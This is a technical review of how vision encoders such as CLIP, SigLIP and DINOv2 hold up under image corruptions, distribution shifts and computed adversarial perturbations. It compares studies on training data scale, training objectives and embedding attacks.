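There is much more evidence about ordinary damage to images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models that had trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The set included CLIP, SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, DINOv2 and ordinary supervised classifiers. They altered ImageNet pictures in five ways and used an existing collection of artworks as a sixth category:

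- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- a pattern of circles laid over the picture at four levels of opacity;
- grids of nested polygons in various colours, laid over it in the same way;
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on a black or noisy background;
- ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of blur, noise, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity;
- ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

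None of these changes is limited by a perturbation budget, and the heaviest circle pattern can move a pixel value by more than half of the full range. People can still recognise the objects. Six volunteers who sorted pictures into ten classes under one of the hardest polygon masks averaged 93.3% accuracy at the mask's highest opacity. On the same task, DINOv2's base model scored 86.5%, CLIP's ViT-B/16 69.1% and a ResNet-50 26.2%.

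Zimmerli and colleagues measure the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. They average it within each category and then across the six. With n for the number of training images, the best-fitting line is

$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}n$$

The formula gives an attack success rate of about 28.3% for CLIP's 400 million training images and about 26.1% for 2 billion. Five times as much data would protect about 2 more of every 100 images that the model classifies correctly without the attack. Tenfold more data would lower the success rate by about 3.2 points, while the matching formula for model size gives a drop of about 13.4 points for a tenfold larger model.

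Individual models can be far from the line. These are the six-category averages for some of the web-scale encoders:

| Encoder | Training images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 400 million | 42.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION | 413 million | 41.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION | 2 billion | 40.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 400 million | 26.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 27.1% |
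| CLIP ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 1.4 billion | 23.1% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 18.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 22 billion | 30.5% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 22 billion | 18.9% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million | 32.6% |
| DINOv2, giant | 142 million | 10.3% |

OpenAI trained its two encoders on the same 400 million image-text pairs, so the formula based on training data size predicts 28.3% for both. This prediction is close for ViT-L/14 but 14 points too low for ViT-B/32.

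### Separating size from data

Developers usually give larger models more data, and across the 36 models the correlation between the two was 0.59. A formula with only one of them therefore credits it with some of the other's effect. To separate them, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}n-12.53\,\log_{10}p$$

Here p is the number of parameters. The gain from ten times more data drops from 3.2 points to about half a point, while the gain from a model ten times larger hardly changes.

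Most of the apparent benefit of data in the first formula came from model size. Among the models they list, those trained on ten times as many images were on average about 1.6 times as large, which raises $\log_{10}p$ by 0.216. Multiplying that by 12.53 gives 2.7 points, and adding the remaining 0.46 gives the original 3.2.

The estimate of 0.46 points per tenfold increase in data may be too low. Pairs of encoders with the same design and a similar data source allow a more direct check. LAION's ViT-B/32 improved by 1.7 points with about five times the data. The ViT-L/14 from MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to reproduce how OpenAI chose its training pairs, improved by 2.8 points with about six times the data. These gains work out to roughly 2.5 and 3.5 points per tenfold increase, much closer to the first formula's 3.2 than to 0.46. This is only two pairs, but the first formula may be the better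 guide to the value of more data for CLIP models.

The size effect holds up well in the DINOv2 family, whose four models used the same training data. The attack success rate fell from 32.6% for the smallest model to 22.1%, 12.6% and 10.3% as the number of parameters rose fiftyfold, a drop of about 13 points per tenfold increase. However, DINOv2's developers trained the three smaller models to imitate the largest, so the four did not learn in quite the same way.

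Parameter count is also a rough measure of encoder size in this study. For CLIP and SigLIP, it includes the text encoder, which never receives the damaged picture. SigLIP 2's base model is listed at 375 million parameters and SigLIP's at 203 million, though both have a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Parameter count also doesn't reflect how finely an encoder divides the picture. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on 2 billion images had a success rate of 30.4%, compared with 40.2% for the LAION ViT-B/32, which had the same amount of training data and almost the same number of parameters. The two were trained on different images, but ViT-B/16 also divides the picture into four times as many patches.

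The data counts also have problems. Zimmerli and colleagues list WebLI at 22 billion images, while Google's SigLIP 2 developers put it at 10 billion, but on a logarithmic scale the difference shifts the prediction by only about a point. The count for Swin-L, a supervised transformer, is a bigger problem. Zimmerli and colleagues list it with 1.2 million training images, but its developers reported results for Swin-L only after pretraining on a much larger version of ImageNet. Its good score therefore probably isn't evidence that a clever design can make up for a small dataset.

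### Does it matter which images?

DINOv2's giant model, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate of the 36 models. The SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images and had higher rates. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection of training images (curation) can matter more than quantity. They also fitted lines relating success rate to the number of training images, one for models trained on web-crawled data and one for the rest. The slopes were almost identical, but the web-crawled models had success rates about 6.6 points higher for the same number of images.

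Curation is only one possible reason for that gap. CLIP classified images zero-shot, whereas the supervised models and DINOv2 had classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Training a classifier on the test's classes may separate those classes more widely, so the same damage changes fewer predictions.

Zimmerli and colleagues compared four ViT-L/14 encoders that they describe as identical in architecture. EVA-CLIP scored more than five points higher than the other three, which they credit to its mixture of two data sources. But EVA-CLIP also starts from a pretrained image encoder, which could explain the difference just as well.

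Filtering also has drawbacks that don't show up in an average. Apple trains its DFN encoders on image-text pairs that another network has selected for quality. The DFN ViT-L/14 handled colour changes better than the MetaCLIP encoder trained on 400 million pairs, but it did worse under the heaviest circle pattern, where the attack succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for MetaCLIP. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which would have been useful training examples. Nobody has tested that explanation by putting such pictures back.

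The web-scale models did better on the art in ImageNet-R, where the success rate was 11.0% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 5.1% for SigLIP's largest model, against 17.9% for the giant DINOv2. The success rate also fell much more steeply with more data on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web datasets contain many drawings and paintings but few images with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions. If so, more data helps mainly because it includes more images like those in the test set.

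Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, reached a compatible result with 84 zero-shot CLIP models trained on 3 million to 2 billion images. They grouped ImageNet photographs by what was unusual about them, such as pose, background or shape, and compared each model's accuracy on a group with its overall accuracy. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed one trend, so accuracy on the unusual photographs rose only in step with overall accuracy. Models trained on OpenAI's pairs followed a different trend. They did better on unusual backgrounds and poses, while the LAION models did better on unusual shapes.

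The 2023 version of the study, Tu, Deng and Gedeon's *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found that the source of the training data also mattered more than its quantity for spotting pictures that belong to none of the known classes.

### Why the trend may not extend to gradient attacks

Zimmerli and colleagues call their changes black-box attacks, and their title refers to adversarial robustness. But the changes don't depend on the model at all. The study doesn't use gradients, and it doesn't use the model's answers to choose the next change, as a query-based attack would. With A for a change fixed in advance, C for the classifier and S for the set of images it got right, the success rate is

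$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x))\neq y\big]$$

where the bold 1 counts an image if the answer is wrong. The white-box version replaces the fixed change with a search:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

A model can lower its error rate on images altered with circles, fog or odd colours by learning to cope with those changes. To lower its worst-case error rate, it must give the right answer for every perturbation within the budget, including patterns that never occur in photographs. Zimmerli and colleagues list their focus on black-box attacks as a limitation and propose using gradient-based attacks to test whether their trends hold.

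Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on the same models and found that they can move in opposite directions. As the pretraining data for ViT-B/16 grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 67.7% on ImageNet-C and from 21.9% to 53.0% on ImageNet-R, but fell from 14.3% to 5.4% under PGD attack. ViT-L/16 improved on all three. Even among models with the same architecture, then, better accuracy on corrupted or unusual images is poor evidence of resistance to adversarial attacks.

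DINOv2 may show a similar reversal with size. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used its small, base and large encoders to find defects in photographs of manufactured products, given four examples of each product. The small encoder did best under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, whereas it did worst of the three in the tests by Zimmerli and colleagues. One proposed explanation is that a small change to the input grows as it passes through more layers. However, the small encoder also did best without an attack, and the detector included a defence that randomly shifts the picture. Only the widening of the small encoder's lead under attack suggests that smaller size helps robustness, and the defence may have contributed to that widening.

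## Does the training objective matter?

The training objective affects an encoder's robustness mainly when the perturbation budget is about a quarter of a grey level (0.25/255). Most of the differences between objectives disappear at 1/255. At the usual budgets of 2/255 to 8/255, encoders trained by image-text matching, self-distillation or masked reconstruction all lose nearly all their accuracy. The ranking also changes with the network design and the attack, so no objective is clearly the most robust, even against very small perturbations.

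### What the losses leave out

| Objective | Example | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive image-text matching | CLIP | A higher similarity with the right caption than with the others in the batch |
| Sigmoid matching | SigLIP | A high similarity for each matching pair and a low one for each mismatched pair |
| Self-distillation | DINO | A student output on one crop that agrees with the teacher's output on another |
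| Masked reconstruction | Masked autoencoders | Accurate pixel values for the hidden patches |
| Captioning | One part of SigLIP 2's training | A high probability for each word of the caption, given the picture |
| Class labels | Supervised ResNets and transformers | A higher score for the right class than for the others |

For one image and one text with cosine similarity s, SigLIP's loss is $\log(1+e^{-z(ts+b)})$. Here z is 1 if the two match and −1 if they don't, and the model learns t and b. Once a matching pair's similarity is well above −b/t, the loss is close to zero, even if a tiny pixel change could bring the similarity back down.

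What helps an attacker is the furthest that the embedding can move within the budget:

$$S_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|$$

All six losses are averages over training examples, and none contains this maximum. Self-distillation comes closest, because the student must match the teacher across different crops of a picture, usually with random colour changes and blur. This discourages some movement of the embedding, but training on random changes is a poor substitute for training on attacks.

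The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the noise tests on CLIP. If all 150,528 pixel values had equal effects, an attacker who chose the sign of every change would move the embedding about 388 times as far as random changes of the same size would. Training can therefore make an encoder almost insensitive to random noise and still leave it very sensitive to a computed perturbation.

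### Does contrastive training make encoders more fragile?

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that the training objective affects robustness. They studied contrastive learning from images alone, where two randomly altered copies of a picture form a matching pair and every other picture in the batch counts as a mismatch. Training therefore pushes the embeddings of two different dog photographs apart, just as it does those of a dog and a lorry, and the embeddings spread out evenly. This leaves the classes loosely packed, with many images so close to a class boundary that a small perturbation can move them across it. CLIP's batches contain similar false mismatches, because the caption of one dog photograph counts as wrong for another.

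To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with and without labels, using a contrastive loss in both cases. With labels, pictures of the same class counted as matches. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class with labels, and 1.19 times without. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the labelled version kept 24.3% accuracy and the unlabelled one 13.7%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 11.9% and 8.7%. They also devised a way to find and drop likely false mismatches during training, which closed up to 68% of the robustness gap with supervised learning. These results are fairly good evidence that false mismatches do some harm, though both versions were still fragile.

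The attacks were also run on existing ImageNet models with different training objectives. SimCLR and MoCo v3 use a contrastive loss, and SwAV sorts images into clusters. BYOL and DINO use self-distillation, which involves no mismatched pairs.

| Encoder | Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 76.7% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
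| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 81.1% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | 78.0% | 51.5% | 14.1% |

Within each design, the contrastive encoders did worst at the smaller budget, as the theory predicts. But at 1/255 even the best self-supervised encoder got only about one image in seven right. Every encoder in the table failed on well over half the images at that budget, so each one's median minimum perturbation, like CLIP's, is below one grey level.

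Three years later, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one and found that the self-supervised models were generally more robust on ImageNet. The contrastive MoCo v3 did best overall. They found no meaningful correlation between robustness and the distances within and between classes.

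The ranking depends on an average over many attacks, some of them very weak. One of the weak attacks changes a single pixel, and all eight models keep 66% to 73% accuracy against it. No model keeps more than 0.2% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

Their PGD attack also seems to have worked poorly at a budget of 0.25/255. (They print the budget as 0.25, but several of their one-step results match those of Gupta and colleagues at 0.25/255.) A well-tuned PGD should lower accuracy more than one-step FGSM, but theirs left SimCLR with 26.6% accuracy, compared with 24.3% under FGSM. At the same budget, Gupta and colleagues reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9% with PGD and 4.4% with AutoAttack. The claim that self-supervised training is safer therefore looks weak.

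Çağatan and colleagues' more useful finding is that changing the network design can reverse which of two training objectives is more robust. In their full results for 40 steps of PGD at 0.25/255, a MoCo v3 ResNet-50 kept 42.6% and a DINO ResNet-50 only 25.9%, but with vision transformers of similar size, DINO kept 51.0% and MoCo 33.5%. If the attack was poorly tuned, all four figures are too high, but FGSM gave the same reversal.

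The rest of the training recipe matters too. All three versions of MoCo use contrastive training, yet under the same attack their ResNet-50s kept 18.0%, 24.1% and 42.6%. The later versions added layers used during training, changed the random image alterations and used larger batches. At 1/255, all three were below 1%.

### What else differs between encoders

Public encoders differ in much more than their loss. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) chose models of similar size to make the comparison fairer, but the supervised models were trained on labelled ImageNet-21k images and the CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They note that they could not control the number or quality of training images because the models were already trained. Patch size and input resolution often differ as well.

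Many encoders also combine several objectives. According to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), DINOv2 adds a masked-prediction task to self-distillation, and the 8-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP goes through masked-image training before it learns to match images with captions. If DINOv2 turned out to be robust, we would not know which part of its training was responsible.

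The classifier also complicates the comparison. An attack on CLIP usually goes through the text embeddings of the class descriptions, while an attack on DINO goes through a linear layer trained on its embeddings. The same movement of the embedding can have very different effects in the two cases, because only movement towards another class changes the answer. Çağatan and colleagues measured the ratio of how far FGSM moved the classifier's scores to how far it moved the embedding. On ImageNet, this ratio was 3.0 for the supervised ResNet-50 and 17.4 for SwAV. Some of that gap may reflect the scale of each encoder's embeddings, but it shows how much a trained classifier can magnify a small shift.

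### Attacking the embedding itself

An embedding attack leaves out the classifier and maximises the distance between the embeddings of the clean and altered images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;d\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x)\big)$$

The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding will be used for. The attack can use PGD, normally starting from a slightly altered copy of the image, because the embedding distance is at its minimum of zero at the original image and the gradient there is also zero.

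*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) had already used this kind of attack on DINO and DINOv2, alongside attacks through classification, segmentation and depth-estimation layers. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) studied it on a larger scale, with 18 encoders of 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, covering DINO, DINOv2, masked autoencoders and four related methods. They tested CLIP and SigLIP separately.

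The attack takes 50 PGD steps to lower the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, after subtracting the average embedding of a set of training images from each. The subtraction matters because some encoders' embeddings share a large common part. Suppose that part has length 10 and the part specific to the image has length 1. Reversing the specific part would lower the cosine similarity from 1 to only 0.98 without the subtraction, but to −1 with it. For the masked autoencoder, subtracting the average lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

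Pulfer and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at 8/255 and aimed for an overall strength of 40 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 grey levels. They saved the altered pictures as PNG files and reloaded them before testing, so the tested perturbations had survived rounding.

The main experiment used DINOv2 for two tasks on the same photographs: naming the object, and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. A vision transformer outputs one vector for each patch and a summary vector called the class token, and the attack can target either. For the small DINOv2 the scores were:

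| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Embedding, class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Embedding, patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Through the classifier | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Through the segmentation layer | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch vectors used neither task, but it damaged classification and segmentation almost as much as the attacks designed for them. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks carry over poorly to other tasks. This is true of the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy at 40.6%, but the classification attack damaged segmentation almost as much as the embedding attack on the class token did. On the base-size DINOv2, the embedding attack on the patch vectors lowered the segmentation score to 7.5, while the segmentation attack lowered it only to 8.9, so the segmentation attack evidently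 had not found the worst perturbation.

Moving the embedding further does not always cause more errors. Attacking the class token moved it to a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the original, nearly the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 7.5% in a separate run. Attacking the patch vectors moved the class token only to −0.3, but accuracy fell to 0.1%. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), an earlier study of DINOv2, found that embeddings roughly perpendicular to the originals were enough to ruin classification and segmentation.

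The attack also worked on image retrieval, where a system has to find other photographs of the same building. On the easy version of the test, the small DINOv2's average precision fell from 82.1% to 0.6%, and the giant version's fell from 85.2% to 7.4%. The attack never used CLIP's text encoder, but it still reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a newer set of ImageNet photographs from 55.95% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

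Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, a model that writes captions and answers questions about pictures, with perturbations computed only on its vision encoder, SigLIP. A standard measure of agreement with human captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 76.9% to 41.6%. SigLIP's sigmoid loss did not keep its embeddings stable, but these scores are not comparable with the accuracy of a linear classifier because they measure the whole PaliGemma system.

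### DINOv2, masked autoencoders and CLIP

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the same study's test of four base-size encoders. Each has a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, and the test images come from ten easy ImageNet classes. MSN is a hybrid method in which a student network gets a partly hidden image and learns to match a teacher network's output for another view of the same image.

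| Encoder | Unaltered images | Embedding attack | Attack through the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 85.0% | 5.4% | not given |
| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 71.5% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| MSN | 85.8% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

DINOv2 did worst under the embedding attack and MSN did best. But under the attack through the classifier, the three encoders with reported results all scored between 4.4% and 5.9%, so MSN's apparent advantage mostly disappeared. Pulfer and colleagues note that the embedding attack was often much less effective than the attack through the classifier across the masked-autoencoder family and the related I-JEPA. Testing with only the embedding attack can therefore make masked training look safer than it is. DINOv2's low score can't be attributed to self-distillation, because it also had far more training images than the other three encoders and uses slightly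 smaller patches.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests DINO and CLIP under the same attack on a picture-similarity task, which compares embeddings directly and needs no classifier. At 4/255, DINO's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 1.1%, and CLIP's fell to 0.0%. A version of DINO fine-tuned on attacked images still scored 72.2%, so adversarial training made a far larger difference than the choice between DINO and CLIP.

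*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) is more favourable to DINOv2. It tested AI-generated image detectors built on CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, a supervised transformer. Neither its own attack nor white-box PGD succeeded more than 62% of the time against the DINOv2 detector. The paper credits this to the "intrinsic stability" of self-supervised features. But the encoders also differ in training data and design, and the detector only has to decide whether a picture is real or synthetic. DINOv2's near-total failure under attack at classification, segmentation and retrieval makes it hard to believe that its features are stable in general.

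White-box results for DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and encoders trained only by captioning are hard to find. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 did best on ImageNet-C of the encoders they compared. Zimmerli and colleagues attacked models with visible image changes and found only modest differences between training types, with average success rates of 27.9% for contrastive, 28.4% for self-supervised and 34.3% for supervised models. Neither result is much evidence about computed perturbations, since one vision transformer in Google's tests of pretraining data improved on ImageNet-C while becoming easier to attack.

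## Why does CLIP cope with sketches but not with tiny pixel changes?

CLIP copes with sketches mainly because web-scale training sets contain millions of drawings, paintings and other artwork. These sets contain almost none of the patterns that an attacker computes, and nothing in CLIP's training limits how far such a pattern can move an embedding. It is less clear why the harmful changes can be so small, and most proposed explanations are still conjecture for CLIP.

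A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of one in nearly every pixel, but the artist didn't use CLIP's weights to choose those differences. An attacker does use them, to calculate a tiny change to each pixel for that encoder and that picture. Sketches are vulnerable to these attacks too, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell to 0.1% when Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it with perturbations of 2/255.

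### Effective robustness

A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual images too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the classifier is good in general. Effective robustness removes that part of the score. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it, following an earlier proposal by Taori and colleagues, as

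$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images. The curve β, fitted to ordinary ImageNet-trained models, predicts acc₂ from acc₁. A model on the curve has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

Wang and colleagues measured both accuracies for CLIP encoders and their supervised counterparts:

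| Test images | Supervised ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Supervised ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 62.7% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles and in odd places) | 35.8% | 39.8% | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 77.8% |

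The supervised ResNet-50 loses more than half its accuracy on the renditions, while CLIP's accuracy stays about the same. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes it easier in one respect for both models. A supervised network with CLIP's lower ImageNet accuracy would presumably score below 35.1% on the renditions, so CLIP's effective robustness there is at least 25 points. On ImageNetV2, CLIP is less accurate than the supervised network, but it loses only 7 points compared with the supervised network's 13.

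CLIP's lead over supervised networks is largest on drawings and other artwork. On ObjectNet, the CLIP and supervised ViT-B/16s are about 2 points apart, and on ImageNet-C's artificial blur and noise, CLIP did worse than the supervised networks.

The measure also depends on using ImageNet as the reference. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpreting CLIP* that when Shi and colleagues used a set of Flickr photographs instead, none of the models they studied, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

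### Training data or captions?

Radford and colleagues could not determine what caused CLIP's effective robustness. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. The size and variety of CLIP's training set and its use of captions all remained possible causes.

Fang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the quantity of data was an unlikely cause. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the image-text pairs with CLIP's loss and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had roughly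 the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The second experiment kept varied web images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took an encoder trained on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, using the contrastive method SimCLR. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had about the same effective robustness.

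They also varied the class descriptions in more than a hundred ways and tested several self-supervised encoders trained on ImageNet, including contrastive ones. Neither the wording nor the training method accounted for CLIP's advantage. All the models trained for these comparisons were much weaker than OpenAI's, so the conclusion depends on the trends continuing at higher accuracy. Still, in both main experiments, the choice of images mattered far more than the captions.

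Crabbé and colleagues looked for traces of this robustness inside the encoders. In many of the robust CLIP models, a few components of the embedding were far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models had such components, and fine-tuning on ImageNet removed them. Such large components may be a useful sign that an encoder trained on varied data, but the finding doesn't show that they cause the robustness.

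### Did CLIP train on the test images?

A dataset taken from the web may contain the sketches used in the tests. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled anything in a public Flickr collection, which partly overlaps with CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on a set of artificially stylized images, so they concluded that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's success on natural shifts. However, the remaining test images may simply have been harder or easier than those removed.

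In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed training images instead. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates among the 400 million LAION pairs, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image, measuring similarity with a CLIP model's embeddings. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

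Retraining CLIP without near-copies of the test images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the near-copies accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But deleting a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals in the training set. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, found that at least 6.4% of the images in an even more heavily pruned version of the dataset were still renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images selected for each group belonged there. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained the same CLIP design from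 scratch on different mixtures and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual datasets:

| Training set of 57 million pairs | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them, although it did slightly better on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. This is the best evidence that CLIP recognises sketches because it trained on sketches. Some of the ability carries over from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing, and models that trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. OpenAI's training set is several times larger, and its share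 of renditions is unknown because the set is private.

CLIP also does badly on some non-adversarial images that are rare on the web. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, and the model classified only 88% of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels.

### Average error and worst-case error

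CLIP can do well on sketches and still fail under attack because accuracy on sketches is an average over a fixed set of images, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image an attacker could produce within the allowed pixel changes. Images that bad almost never arise by chance.

A rough calculation shows how rare they are. Suppose that all n pixel values affect the gap between the top two classes equally, and that each value moves up or down by the full budget at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of reaching at least a fraction r of the largest possible effect is at most

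$$e^{-nr^2/2}$$

CLIP's ViT-B/32 typically fails when an attacker changes pixel values by about 0.2/255, so with a limit of 4/255 the attacker needs only a twentieth of the largest possible effect. For n = 150,528 and r = 1/20, the bound on the chance that random noise has that effect is less than 1 in 10⁸¹. The real chance is higher because some pixel values affect the output more than others, but CLIP's accuracy hardly changed in the noise tests.

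If the direction of a perturbation matters this much, one computed for another network should harm CLIP far less than one of the same size computed for CLIP itself. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. A one-step FGSM attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 to 5.9% when they used CLIP's own gradients, but only to 53.2% when they used gradients from a supervised ResNet-152.

This explains how both results can be true, and it is hardly disputed. But it applies to any classifier, and it doesn't explain why pixel changes of 0.2 grey levels, rather than 20, are enough to make CLIP fail.

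### A loss that allows steep changes

None of the usual training losses penalises an encoder whose embedding changes steeply with the pixels. One measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|_\infty$$

holds for every pair of images. *Off the Rails* (2026), which studies attacks on driving software, states that this constant is typically very large in modern encoders because they combine so many layers. To take invented numbers, 12 layers that each stretched a small change by a factor of 1.5 would together stretch it about 130-fold.

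A loss that penalised steepness should make the same network harder to attack. Adversarial training penalises steepness indirectly, and it made DINO far more robust in the picture-similarity test. The lack of such a penalty is therefore almost certainly part of the explanation.

The lack of a penalty on steepness can't be the whole explanation, because a loss that allows steepness doesn't necessarily produce it. Ordinary supervised training has no such penalty either, yet on ImageNet the supervised networks withstood changes four to ten times as large as those that fooled CLIP.

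The Lipschitz constant is also a crude measure, because it describes only the steepest change anywhere, and steepness varies between inputs. Xing and colleagues added random noise of up to 4/255 to ordinary images and to images already altered by PGD. The altered images' embeddings moved unusually little, apparently because the attack had shifted the images to a region where the encoder is less sensitive to random changes. Only stronger noise moved their embeddings far.

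### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. An attacker who adds that texture to a photograph of a dog is adding a pattern that predicts "cat" in the network's training data.

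If so, a network should be able to learn something useful from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered images towards a wrong class and labelled them with that class, so a picture of a dog altered towards "cat" was labelled "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. Gorton and Lewis (2025) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network trained on these images still classified unaltered images correctly.

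That is strong evidence that the perturbations carry information about classes, but there is another possible explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation may activate many useful features at once, in a combination that happens to produce the wrong class, even if none of those features is fragile by itself. Fort found that an airplane image altered to match "frog" also matches "toad", which fits both explanations.

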